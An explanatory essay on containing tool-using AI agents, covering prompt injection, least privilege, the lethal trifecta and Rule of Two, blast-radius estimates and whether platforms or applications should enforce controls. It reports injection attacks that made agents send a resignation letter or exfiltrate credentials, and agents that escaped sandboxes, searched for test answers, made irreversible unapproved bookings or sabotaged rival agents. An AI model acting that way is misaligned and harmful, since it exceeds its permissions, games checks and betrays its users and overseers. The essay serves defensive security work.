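# Containing AI agents that use tools: what the platform should enforce and what the application should

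## What containing an agent means, and who could do it

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model calls tools in a loop to reach a goal. A tool is any function or service the agent can call to read data or to act, such as an email account, a payment service or a shell (the program through which a computer accepts typed commands). Containing an agent means limiting what it can do with its tools, so that the damage stays small when it goes wrong. An agent counts as compromised whenever it acts against its owner's wishes, whether because of an attacker, a careless user or its own error. Its blast radius is the most damage it could do with its access if it were compromised.

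*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools. NIST asked only about agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. A program that can send emails or pay invoices can do more than mislead the person reading its text, so it needs limits on what it can reach.

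### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the loop runs in Codex CLI, an OpenAI agent that writes software on a programmer's own machine. If the programmer asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces the project, the harness, which is the software around the model, first builds a prompt. The prompt contains the standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and whether it may use the network, and finally the programmer's request. The harness then sends the prompt to the model.

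The model's output is either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call. Here it is a request to run a shell command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times in one turn, until the model produces a message.

Outside text enters the prompt when the harness appends a tool's output. A stranger may have written the README, but it reaches the model in the same prompt as the programmer's request. The harness labels some parts of the prompt as more important than others, but the model receives those labels only as more input. Each new turn includes the conversation so far, along with its tool outputs, so a sentence the agent read in the first minute can still influence it an hour later.

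An agent affects things outside itself through its tool calls. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the files it has changed, not its closing message. Some calls, such as fetching a web page, bring text in but also send data out, because they have to make a request. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, describes a common attack that exploits this, in which an adversary tricks the agent into opening a web address with private data written into it.

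Codex also accepts tools from other suppliers, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, which lets a program reach only listed files, processes and networks. The sandbox does not cover MCP tools, which must enforce their own limits.

### Prompt injection, and harm without an attacker

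Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads, so that the agent follows them. OpenAI staged one against its own browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, an automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. The agent was supposed to draft an out-of-office reply, but it scanned the inbox, found the planted email, and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

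The agent in that test had permission to read the inbox and send mail, and the attacker's text arrived as an ordinary email, so nobody had to break into anything. The Frontier Model Forum traces the weakness to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Its brief calls this kind of attack indirect because the hostile text came from a source the agent consulted. In a direct injection, the text comes through the user's own prompt.

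Chatbots have the same weakness, but the consequences are smaller. Anthropic (2026), in its reply to NIST, says that a manipulated chatbot produces a bad answer, while a manipulated agent takes a bad action. A person can read a bad answer and discard it, but the resignation letter is sent before anyone reads it. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* says a hijacked browser agent could also use its user's access to transfer money or delete cloud files. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) acknowledges that an agent becomes a higher-value target as it becomes more useful. OpenAI trained Atlas against such attacks but, as eWeek reports, does not expect ever to solve the problem fully, which is the main reason to plan for attacks that succeed.

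An agent can also do harm without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, described an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. Anthropic gives a hypothetical case in which an agent without email access finds that it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. The agent has used only access that somebody gave it. Anthropic argues that the standard US definition of a security incident, which depends on acts "without lawful authority", does not fit such a case.

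Neither example involves an attacker, so a detector that looks for attackers would not catch the problem in either one. Limiting an agent's access works whatever the cause, provided the access allowed is narrow enough, but it is easy to allow too much. In the calendar example, whoever withheld the email account had probably not thought of the calendar as a way to send messages.

### Four layers

Anthropic divides an agent into four layers that together determine what it can do: the model, the tools, the harness and the execution environment. In an example from Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), an employee asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The model reads the photographs and works out the steps. The expense software is a tool, and without it the agent can read a receipt but cannot file it. The harness runs the loop and may include rules, such as never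 submitting a claim without the user's confirmation. The execution environment is where the agent runs, together with the files, websites and systems it can reach. An agent on a laptop inside a company network can reach different data from one on a personal phone, and the stakes differ too.

A harness rule can be an instruction in the prompt or a check in code. If the prompt tells the model to ask for confirmation, the model will usually do so but sometimes may not. Code that holds back every submission until the user clicks a button enforces the rule regardless of what the model tries to do.

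Most security testing targets the model. Anthropic argues that this is the wrong way to measure potential damage, because the same successful injection does little harm inside a tight sandbox with narrow tool permissions and a great deal where the agent has broad access to files and stored passwords. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same argument in nearly the same terms, but its brief cites Anthropic's submission, so the two should not be counted as independent support. The claim hardly needs such support, though, because an agent cannot leak a password that never enters its environment.

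### Supervising an agent and containing it

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes broadly two ways to limit the damage an agent can do. One is to have a person or another program supervise the agent and approve or stop particular actions. The other is to contain the agent by limiting its access, using sandboxes, virtual machines (simulated computers with their own files and processes), egress controls (rules on what traffic may leave the agent's environment and where it may go) or similar boundaries. A supervised agent keeps all its access, so nothing else stops a bad action that the supervisor misses. Anthropic found that users paid less attention to each approval request as they saw more of them.

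Controls can also be deterministic or probabilistic. A deterministic control applies a fixed rule, such as allowing an agent to send mail only to addresses inside the company, and gives the same answer every time. A probabilistic control relies on a model's judgement, so it misses some cases. Examples include a classifier that reads each outgoing message and blocks the ones that look suspicious, and training that makes the agent's own model harder to fool.

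Probabilistic controls can be very good. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, one of its earlier models, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt in a prompt-injection benchmark from the firm Gray Swan. The figure rose to around 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses, and an attacker who can send email for free has little reason to stop after one attempt.

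Deterministic controls have a different weakness, which is that they are blunt. The rule about company addresses blocks a legitimate message to a supplier, and it allows a leak to any company mailbox that an attacker has taken over. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that such controls alone may not achieve the desired balance between security and usefulness, and recommends adding probabilistic ones. Some designs try to make fixed rules more precise. CaMeL, one that the Forum describes, turns the user's command into a program in a restricted language. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and enforces the security policy at every step. It can therefore refuse to let text from a stranger's email steer the program.

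### The same problem before language models

Computer scientists worked on most of this decades ago. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives data to somebody else's program and wants to stop the program from passing it to the program's owner. Forbidding the program to call any other program would be enough, but Lampson judged such total isolation "quite impractical", and it would not work for agents, which need to call tools. He sorted the escape routes into storage that others can read, covert channels that nobody meant for communication (a program can signal by slowing the computer down), and legitimate channels, such as the bill for the service, in which a program could encode data. A hijacked agent's outgoing email is a legitimate channel in this sense. Lampson also held that when a confined program calls another that the customer does not trust,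 the second program must be confined too. Codex leaves the confinement of MCP tools to others.

Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles. The best known is least privilege, which means giving every program and user only the access the job needs. Their first reason for it was that it limits the damage from accidents and errors, even without an attacker. They also advised refusing access by default and listing what is permitted, now called an allowlist, and checking every access. A gateway, a checkpoint outside the agent that all its tool calls must pass through, applies that last principle to agents.

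Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story about a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills. The compiler was acting on both its own authority and its user's, and had no way to keep them separate. An email agent that uses its owner's access to follow a stranger's message is in much the same position. Narrower permissions would have protected the billing file but not the statistics file, which the compiler needed to write. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its use. The compiler would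 then write debugging output only with the token its user had supplied.

### The parties

Six parties have some hold on an agent, and each can limit different things.

| Party | What it does | What it can limit directly |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Trains the model | How readily the model follows injected instructions |
| Platform provider | Supplies the environment in which other people's agents run | The agent's isolation and its network access |
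| Application developer | Builds a particular agent for a particular job | Which tools the agent has, and how it may use them |
| Deploying organisation | Puts the agent to work on its own data and systems | Which data and accounts the agent can reach |
| Tool provider | Runs or supplies a service the agent calls | What a call to that service can do |
| User | Gives the agent its tasks | Which connections and actions to allow |

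Published lists of roles differ in length. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry coalition on AI security, has eight roles, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) refers to five.

"Platform" is the word most likely to mislead, because it can refer to several things. CoSAI uses "AI platform provider" for cloud companies, services that offer a model over the internet, and a company's own infrastructure team. It has a separate role, "agentic platform and framework providers", for those who supply the software that runs the loop. An operating system can be a platform too. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, builds its sandbox from mechanisms in macOS and Linux. For containment, the relevant platform is the one that supplies the environment in which other people's agents run, and any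 of these can do that.

One firm may also fill several roles. Anthropic trains Claude, builds the claude.ai application with it, and operates the containers where claude.ai runs code. If a bank builds its own agent on Claude and runs it on its own servers, Anthropic is the model provider, and the bank's infrastructure team is the platform provider for the bank's developers. If a contract assigns a duty to "the platform" without naming a firm or team, each party can assume the duty belongs to someone else.

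A platform-level control is one that the platform provider enforces on every agent in its environment, whatever the agent's purpose. An application-level control is one that the developer builds for a particular agent, using knowledge of its job. In an example from CoSAI, a prompt injection gets past the guardrails (the checks on inputs and outputs) of a customer-service chatbot, and the chatbot exposes personal data from a connected database. CoSAI makes the platform provider accountable for tenant isolation, which keeps different cloud customers' processes apart, and the application developer accountable for controlling which data the chatbot can read.

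In this case the data can leak even if tenant isolation works perfectly, because the chatbot and the database belong to the same tenant. Stopping the leak requires a rule such as "read only the record of the customer now in the conversation". A cloud company that runs thousands of different agents cannot know that this is the right rule, but it can provide the means to enforce it. CoSAI expects platform providers to offer basic identity and access management, and their customers to use it to set their own access policies.

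## Estimating the damage a compromised agent could do

How tightly to limit an agent depends on how much damage it could do without the limits, so the first step is to estimate how likely the agent is to fail and how much damage a failure would do.

### Chance and size

In *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, Anthropic argues that better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the chance of failure, while the potential damage grows as agents become more capable and people give them more access. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. By May, that level of access was routine. Anthropic says it allows this because refusing would now mean giving up too much useful work, since an agent can do what once took a person or a team. It did hold back one model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April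 2026 because it judged the potential damage too great.

Anthropic does not work out whether the overall risk has gone up or down. For example, if the chance of failure halves while the damage triples, the expected loss rises by 50%.

Some evidence also goes against the first half of the claim. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested attacks on agents built on four models and found that the more capable models tended to be easier to steer into misusing their access, because they followed complicated instructions better. However, four models is a small sample, and the ones named, such as GPT-5, are no longer current.

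A small chance of compromise per run also adds up over many runs. If each run has at least a chance ε of compromise, whatever happened in earlier runs, *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) gives a lower bound of 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ on the chance of at least one compromise in n runs. With ε at one in a thousand, the bound is 63% after 1,000 runs and 99% after 5,000. The formula assumes constant attack, but most runs are not attacked, so the real figure will usually grow more slowly. Still, an organisation that runs agents all day should expect an attack to succeed at some point.

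The damage a compromised agent does can change even when the chance of a compromise stays the same. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) reports a test that measured the two separately. Five small open models worked on file, calendar, mail and payment tasks in which the retrieved text contained malicious instructions. Each request a model produced was then submitted unchanged under four kinds of authorisation, one broad and three limited to the task. The models chose 2,054 actions outside their tasks, of which 1,649 went through with the broad credential and none with the limited ones. This result depends heavily on the researcher having supplied the correct permissions for every task in advance, which a real organisation would have to work out for itself.

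A rough scale helps even when nobody can quantify the loss. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) measures how often an attack succeeds and separately rates how far a hijacking spreads on a five-level scale. At the third level, for example, the effect reaches the agent's sandbox but not the host machine.

### Three sources of failure

Anthropic sorts failures by source. The first is user misuse, which can be malicious or careless, as when an employee runs a destructive command they don't understand. The second is model misbehaviour, where the model takes a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Less capable models make more mistakes, while more capable ones are better at getting around restrictions. The third is outside attack, which covers prompt injection and ordinary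 hacking of the software around the model.

Real cases do not always fit one category. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. It looked like routine setup instructions, but one step told Claude to read the file holding the employee's cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The attacker was an outsider, but the instruction came from the user, so a check that compares the agent's actions with the user's wishes would have found no mismatch. The potential damage depended on what the credentials gave access to.

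### Harm within the agent's permissions

The agent that passed on a message through a calendar invitation used only access that somebody had given it. In the same reply to NIST, Anthropic imagines another agent that is barred from the personnel system but works out employees' salaries by combining budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. The agent had permission to read all of these. An inventory showing no access to the personnel system would miss this risk, so the estimate should also cover what the agent could infer from what it can read.

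OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that notices a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewal commits the company to a new contract, which was not part of the task.

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) tested this kind of behaviour with pairs of agents preparing separate software releases on shared machines. Each agent had permission to cancel the other's jobs, although its written assignment covered only its own. When the harness did not list interference among the available actions, no agent interfered, although the tool was available. When the harness listed it, stated the payoff and rewarded the agents for beating each other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 episodes, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and GLM-5 in 18. These changes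 made harm much more likely, but the possible damage stayed the same because the agents' permissions did not change.

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, did not interfere in any of 100 episodes, which fits Anthropic's claim that failures are becoming less likely. But Kanchi found that an agent could cause the same harm another way. In a simulated queue of security incidents, it could exaggerate the severity of its own incident to push the other agent's incident out of a shared slot. This was within both its permissions and its assignment, and neither of the defences Kanchi tested detected it.

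### Making the estimate

OpenAI offers three measures. The reachable surface is everything the agent can access, do or contact. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible when the controls are working. The maximum completed effect is the most serious thing the agent can finish before another person or system must make a decision. An agent that sends emails has a much larger maximum completed effect than one that only drafts them, even if both have the same access to a mailbox.

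The estimate can start with four lists: what the agent can read, change, spend and send. A shop's customer-support agent might be able to read customer records, help articles and incoming messages. It might also be able to change delivery addresses, spend money by issuing refunds, and send chat replies and web requests. The lists should come from the settings of the systems involved, not from the agent's instructions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of the agent's capabilities.

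Next, for each credential, the assessor should ask what access it gives beyond what the task needs. The excess is often large. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which identities on several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs attached to software projects) had more privilege than they needed. Those figures describe existing systems to which companies are now adding agents. For agents themselves, *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills, which are packaged instructions for particular jobs, and confirmed excess privilege in 6,590, about one in ten. Some excess is indirect. For example, an agent that cannot delete a backup may still be able to use a service that issues credentials, one of which may allow the deletion.

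The assessor then needs to include harm the agent could cause indirectly, through other agents or in later sessions. If the agent can give tasks to a second agent, the estimate should include some of the second agent's access. Many agents also save preferences, summaries and notes for later sessions, and an injected instruction that gets into those notes loads again each time the agent starts. Anthropic points out that by then the text has already passed the defences, and the agent appears to be reasoning normally from notes it trusts. An agent can also mislead itself without an attack, by saving a wrong inference and later treating it as settled.

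One compromised session can put at risk everything that later sessions reading the same memory can access. The likelihood of this is still poorly measured. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found published attacks that plant false memories through ordinary queries, but no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions.

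The estimate should then consider which actions can be undone. A wrong delivery address is easy to correct if the old one is on file, and a payment may be recoverable, but the leak of a medical record cannot be reversed. Reading data changes nothing in the system, but OpenAI rightly counts it as potentially irreversible because the data may then be disclosed. Backups make deletion reversible only if the agent cannot delete them too, so whoever lists an action as reversible should check that the agent's credentials do not give it access to the means of recovery.

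The last question is how long a failure would go unnoticed. For damage that accumulates, such as copied records or improper refunds, the loss is roughly the rate multiplied by the time until somebody stops it, up to the limit of what the agent can reach. That time can be long because, as Anthropic warns, when an injected instruction has steered an agent into leaking data, the log contains only a successful, authorised call. If the shop would learn of a leak only from a customer complaint, the assessor should assume that the leak would continue for weeks.

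### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A full estimate takes time, but a quick test can show whether an agent is exposed to the most common disaster, data theft. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. He argues that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into handing over the data. The attack needs all three, so removing any one of them blocks it, however easily the model can be tricked.

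A single tool can expose an agent to untrusted content, give it access to private data, and let it send that data out. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code repositories, and publish proposed changes containing data from those repositories.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties in one session:

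- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it changes state or communicates externally

An agent should not run without supervision if it needs all three of these capabilities: reading untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and sending messages or making other changes. Meta gives the example of an email assistant that receives spam telling it to forward the user's private mail. To remove the first capability, the developer could let the assistant read only mail from trusted senders. Running it without real data would remove the second. To remove the third, the developer could let it write only to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft before it is sent.

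Property C is wider than Willison's third element, which fixes a real gap, because an agent that reads strangers' messages and can wipe a database can do serious harm without any data leaving. Willison (2025) welcomes the change in *New prompt injection papers* but objects that Meta's diagram labelled A plus C as "safe", although untrusted text that triggers changes can do damage even where there is no private data. A Meta researcher replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk". The reply is fair, but it leaves the developer to decide which systems matter, and the salary example shows how easy it is to get that wrong.

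Both tests assess the risk from attackers. An agent with B and C but no untrusted input passes the Rule of Two and can still delete the wrong emails because it misread an ambiguous request. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

Memory causes a further problem, because Meta counts the properties within a session and restarts the count in a new one. Suppose an agent browses the web on Monday and saves a note, then on Tuesday reads the note in a session with access to private data and email. Each session passes the test, but an attack that spans both has all three properties. Stored memory should therefore count as untrusted input if any session that reads untrusted text can write to it.

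### A worked example: 200,000 records

Suppose the shop's support agent can look up and edit any of 200,000 customer records, reads whatever customers send, and can fetch any web page, which also gives it a way to send data out. Hidden instructions in one customer's attachment could then be enough to make it copy the entire database to an outside server. The figures in this example are illustrative.

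How fast a compromised agent could copy the records depends on the lookup tool. At one record per second, copying all 200,000 takes about 56 hours, and staff who check the logs once a day would stop it after at most 86,400 records. If the tool returns 1,000 records per call, the agent needs only 200 calls, and a daily check would be too late to stop it.

| Set-up | Records one hijacked session could leak | Records it could alter | Who controls the change |
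|---|---|---|---|
| Full access, open internet | 200,000 | 200,000 | Starting point |
| One customer per session, open internet | 1 | 1 | The application developer ties the session to a customer; the deploying organisation's database enforces it |
| Full access, no outbound route except the chat | None to an outside server; up to 200,000 to an attacker in the chat | 200,000 | The platform provider blocks the traffic; the developer says which destinations the agent needs |
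| Both limits | None to an outside server; 1 to the customer in the chat | 1 | All three |

In the second set-up, when a customer logs in, the shop issues a credential that opens only that customer's record. The model cannot widen this access, so an attacker who logs in as a customer can reach only that customer's record. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) predicts that limits of this kind will hold even as agents become more capable.

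However, the figure of one record is per session. If an attacker plants instructions in a help article that the agent reads in every conversation, and nobody notices for five days, the attack could affect up to 2,000 records at 400 conversations a day. That is 1% of the database, which is a great improvement but still a reportable breach in many countries. The one-record figure also holds only if the agent keeps separate memory for each customer. With shared notes, one customer's details could turn up in another's conversation.

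Cutting off the internet gives a less clear result, because a support agent still has to answer people. An attacker who planted text on a web page gets nothing, since the agent can no longer contact an outside server, but an attacker in the chat window can ask for other people's records and read the replies. The agent can also still corrupt or erase all 200,000 records, which requires no outbound connection.

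Who does the work in the last column also depends on who runs the agent. OpenAI notes that if the shop uses a provider's platform, the provider takes on much of the responsibility for infrastructure, but the shop still decides which data the agent may access.

### Grading autonomy

The estimate also depends on how much the agent does before a person reviews its work. *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from AWS, separates agency, the range of actions an agent may take, from autonomy, how far it acts without human intervention. It sorts agents into four scopes and illustrates each with a calendar assistant.

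| Scope | What the agent may do | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | Read and report | Finds free times; a person books the meeting |
| 2. Prescribed agency | Make changes that a person approves | Proposes a time and asks before sending the invitation |
| 3. Supervised agency | Carry out a task that a person started | Books the best time without asking |
| 4. Full agency | Start tasks by itself | Reads a meeting summary and books the follow-up |

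AWS uses the scopes to decide how strict the controls outside the agent should be, but they also help answer the last question in the estimate. In Scope 2, a person sees a bad action before it takes effect, if they are paying attention. In Scope 3, the user at least knows that a task is under way. In Scope 4, there may be nobody waiting for a result who would notice a mistake.

AWS's four scopes are a poor measure of potential damage. A support agent that can only read belongs in Scope 1, the lowest, but if it has access to 200,000 records and the open internet, it could leak them all, because fetching a web page also sends data. Agency and autonomy also rise together across the scopes, although AWS notes that an agent can have a lot of one and little of the other. An agent's scope should be listed with the number of records it can reach.

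## Deciding whether the platform or the application should enforce a control

Limiting the shop's support agent meant blocking its web traffic and restricting it to one customer's record at a time. Any competent platform provider could do the first, but the second required somebody who knew what the agent was for. Many controls could be enforced by either the platform or the application, and the choice affects how well they work and who bears the consequences when they fail.

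### The security box

In January 2026 NIST asked for comments on securing agents. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, replied that organisations should put each agent inside a "security box". AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* says the box enforces fixed rules from outside the agent and handles everything that passes between the agent and the outside world. The software that enforces these rules never treats an attacker's text as an instruction, so no wording can make it allow an exception.

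In *Agent Safety is a Box*, a post on his personal blog, AWS engineer Marc Brooker explains how to contain agents in the cloud. In his design, each agent session runs in its own isolated environment, which blocks all network traffic except to a gateway. The gateway determines which tools the agent has and what it may do with each.

Brooker accepts that training and careful prompts help an agent finish its work, but thinks they cannot make it safe. People use agents because agents find solutions that nobody planned, and a developer who tries to limit what a model can consider works against that ability. A fixed rule in the gateway, such as a shop's cap on refunds, doesn't limit what the model can consider and still lets the shop calculate how much it could lose.

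There is good evidence against relying on defences inside the model. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), a Washington think tank's response to NIST, cites a test of 12 defences that were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. Attackers who adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time. *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale AI risks, adds that a second AI model supervising the first could fall for the same tricks, whereas a fixed control "cannot be deceived because it does not reason".

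AWS sells a box of this kind. Its AgentCore product includes the isolated environment, the gateway and a language for writing the rules, so AWS gains if customers and standards bodies accept its argument. Mallah's institute sells no such product and reaches much the same conclusion, which makes the argument more credible.

However, the argument covers where a control should be but not who should run it. An application developer can put a fixed check on the server that issues refunds, and the shop can set permissions in its own database. The agent cannot rewrite either. A check in the harness is less secure if the agent has a shell on the same machine, because the agent may be able to edit the harness's files.

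The box also stops only what its rules forbid. A gateway that allowed calendar edits would not have stopped the agent that passed on a message through a calendar invitation. AWS also expects that specialised AI agents might one day replace some of the box's fixed rules, once experience supports it. Attackers could then try to persuade those agents, which they can't do with fixed rules.

### One fix for every customer, and one flaw

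A platform provider can repair a flaw once and protect every customer. It can also do work that few customers could do themselves. For example, AWS runs agents in Firecracker, which gives each one a small virtual machine. AWS has formally verified key parts of Firecracker, proving mathematically that the code meets its specification.

A shared gateway also saves work. A company with 50 agents and 40 tools has 2,000 possible agent-tool pairs to control, and AWS argues that managing access separately for each agent becomes unworkable. The gateway puts the checks in one place, although somebody still has to decide which pairs to allow.

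When the platform enforces a control, one flaw can expose every customer at once. Mallah warns that agents that share a model can have correlated failures, and that the total risk may be orders of magnitude larger than the risk from a single agent. A shared sandbox or gateway creates the same problem.

Suppose 1,000 companies each build their own sandbox, and each has a 1% chance of a serious breach in a year. On average, ten will have one each year, and if the failures are independent, a year with hundreds of breaches is practically impossible. Now suppose they all move to a shared platform that has a 0.1% chance in a year of a flaw that exposes everyone. The average falls from ten breaches a year to one, but if the flaw occurs, all 1,000 companies are breached together.

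Each company is safer on the platform, but an insurer or a government, which has to deal with the losses of all of them, might still prefer that they use different platforms. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association, told NIST that using many vendors with good security records can reduce the risk of one failure harming many companies at once. That works only if the vendors don't all depend on the component that fails, such as the same operating system.

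### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to avoid it. For many controls on agents, that party is the platform provider. If a sound sandbox takes 200 working days to build and 1,000 developers each build one, they spend 200,000 days. A platform provider could spend 2,000 days building one for all of them, ten times as long as any one developer, and still reduce the total by 99%.

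The difference matters most for small firms. ACT | The App Association (2026), which represents small and medium-sized software companies, says that smaller teams may have neither dedicated compliance staff nor a large security budget. It also says that those with the knowledge and ability to reduce a risk should have incentives to do so, which is close to Calabresi's principle.

Detection can also be easier for the platform. Hayum and colleagues note that cloud companies can directly see sudden increases in service calls, unusual data transfers and odd patterns of computer use. A developer with one agent has much less activity to compare against.

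But who can prevent harm with the least effort depends on the control. A platform provider would have to learn 1,000 different jobs to decide which records each agent should read, while each developer already knows the job their own agent does. The provider may also have promised not to look at customers' data. AWS, for example, says that neither it nor the model providers access customers' prompts and responses on Bedrock, its service for running models. Customers have good reasons to want that promise, but it keeps AWS's staff from learning what a task is supposed to involve.

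Calabresi's argument also depends on the loss falling on the party that could have prevented it. If the shop loses its customers after a breach and the platform provider loses very little, the provider has little reason to spend money on preventing the breach, even if it could do so cheaply.

### Lock-in and gatekeepers

A small developer who relies on a platform for security may find it hard to leave. Brooker's sample policy uses Cedar, an open-source language, but identifies the user, the tool and the gateway by their AgentCore names. A customer who moved to another provider could keep using Cedar but would have to replace every AgentCore name and test the rules again.

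TechNet (2026), an association of technology executives, raises a related worry about agent identity. Before accepting an agent's request, a service may check who deployed the agent, whom it is acting for and what it is allowed to do. TechNet fears that requiring an expensive certificate or a token from one platform for a trusted identity would create a "pay to play" system that shuts out start-ups, open-source projects and public bodies. It thinks such a system would also concentrate risk by pushing everyone towards a few providers.

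Anthropic told NIST that companies standing between agents and websites could block agents that identify themselves, or charge them a fee. Developers would then have a reason to hide what their agents are, which would make security worse. Anthropic makes a browser agent, so it would have to pay such fees too. It also does some gatekeeping itself by reviewing the connectors in its official directory, but it lets users add others.

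TechNet and Anthropic both recommend open standards as the remedy. Open standards make it easier to change providers and harder for one company to charge for access. They do less to reduce the work of moving, because most of the work of setting up security rules is fitting them to a company's own tools and accounts.

### What only the application knows

The main argument for enforcing a control in the application is that only its developer and the organisation using it know what the task permits. Hayum and colleagues give an example in which an agent reads an email from Bob and replies that it will attend a meeting. A planning model fixes the sequence of steps before the agent reads any outside text, so a hidden instruction in Bob's email cannot add new ones. The instruction can still change the address on the reply, because the agent takes that address from the email. The agent then carries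 out the planned steps but sends the reply to the attacker.

A platform that has no information about the task cannot distinguish an email that should be blocked from an ordinary one. To block it, the system needs a rule such as "send only to people on the user's approved contact list". That rule would suit many personal assistants, but it would stop a sales agent from writing to new people, which is its job. If the platform provider loosened the rule for every application so that the sales agent could work, personal assistants could send the emails the rule was meant to block.

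Anthropic similarly argues that outsiders can test defences in the model in a standard way because those defences are general, while controls in a product depend on who its users are and how they work. Whether an action is serious may also depend on circumstances about which the model has no information.

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) contains a well-known argument of this kind about computer networks. Its example is a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The network can check the data on every link, but the file can also be corrupted on a disk, in memory or by the copying software, so the program has to compare the finished copy with the original anyway. Saltzer, Reed and Clark concluded that only the application at the two ends could fully ensure that the copy was correct, but that partial checks inside the network were sometimes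 useful for improving performance.

They also described a case at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where programmers relied on a network that checked data on each link. A faulty machine between the links swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it passed on. The link checks missed these errors because they happened in the machine's memory, and source files of an operating system were gradually corrupted. A developer can make the same mistake by assuming that a good sandbox will also stop an agent from showing one customer another customer's order.

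The comparison is limited because Saltzer, Reed and Clark assumed that the programs at the ends were built to do the job correctly and that the network might fail. With an agent, an attacker may control the model at one end. The application can still enforce controls specific to its task, but only in code that the model cannot change.

Timing is different too, because a program can resend a file that arrives damaged, but nobody can take back a leaked record. A platform control that prevents only some leaks is therefore worth much more than a performance improvement.

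Saltzer, Reed and Clark themselves made an exception that applies closely to containment. They thought applications should encrypt their own data, but accepted that a network might also encrypt all traffic to stop a misbehaving program from deliberately sending out information. They considered this a separate requirement from controlling which data each user may see, and held that neither mechanism could fully meet both requirements. Similarly, a platform can keep a compromised agent from contacting an unknown server, while the application determines whose records the agent may read.

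### Mechanism from the platform, policy from the application

These arguments lead to a middle position in which the platform supplies the mechanism that enforces the rules and the application supplies the rules, or policy. The idea dates back at least to Hydra, an experimental operating system of the 1970s that deliberately separated mechanism from policy. With AWS's gateway, AWS provides software that can inspect the individual parameters of every tool call, and the customer writes the rules it applies.

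The arrangement fails if nobody writes the policy. Hayum and colleagues expect that most users will not write it if security takes manual effort. Experience with cloud services supports this expectation. The services in the vendor's analysis had offered detailed permission settings for years, yet the analysis found identities using only 1% of their permissions. Mallah describes permission limits as well established in cybersecurity but "severely underimplemented" for agents.

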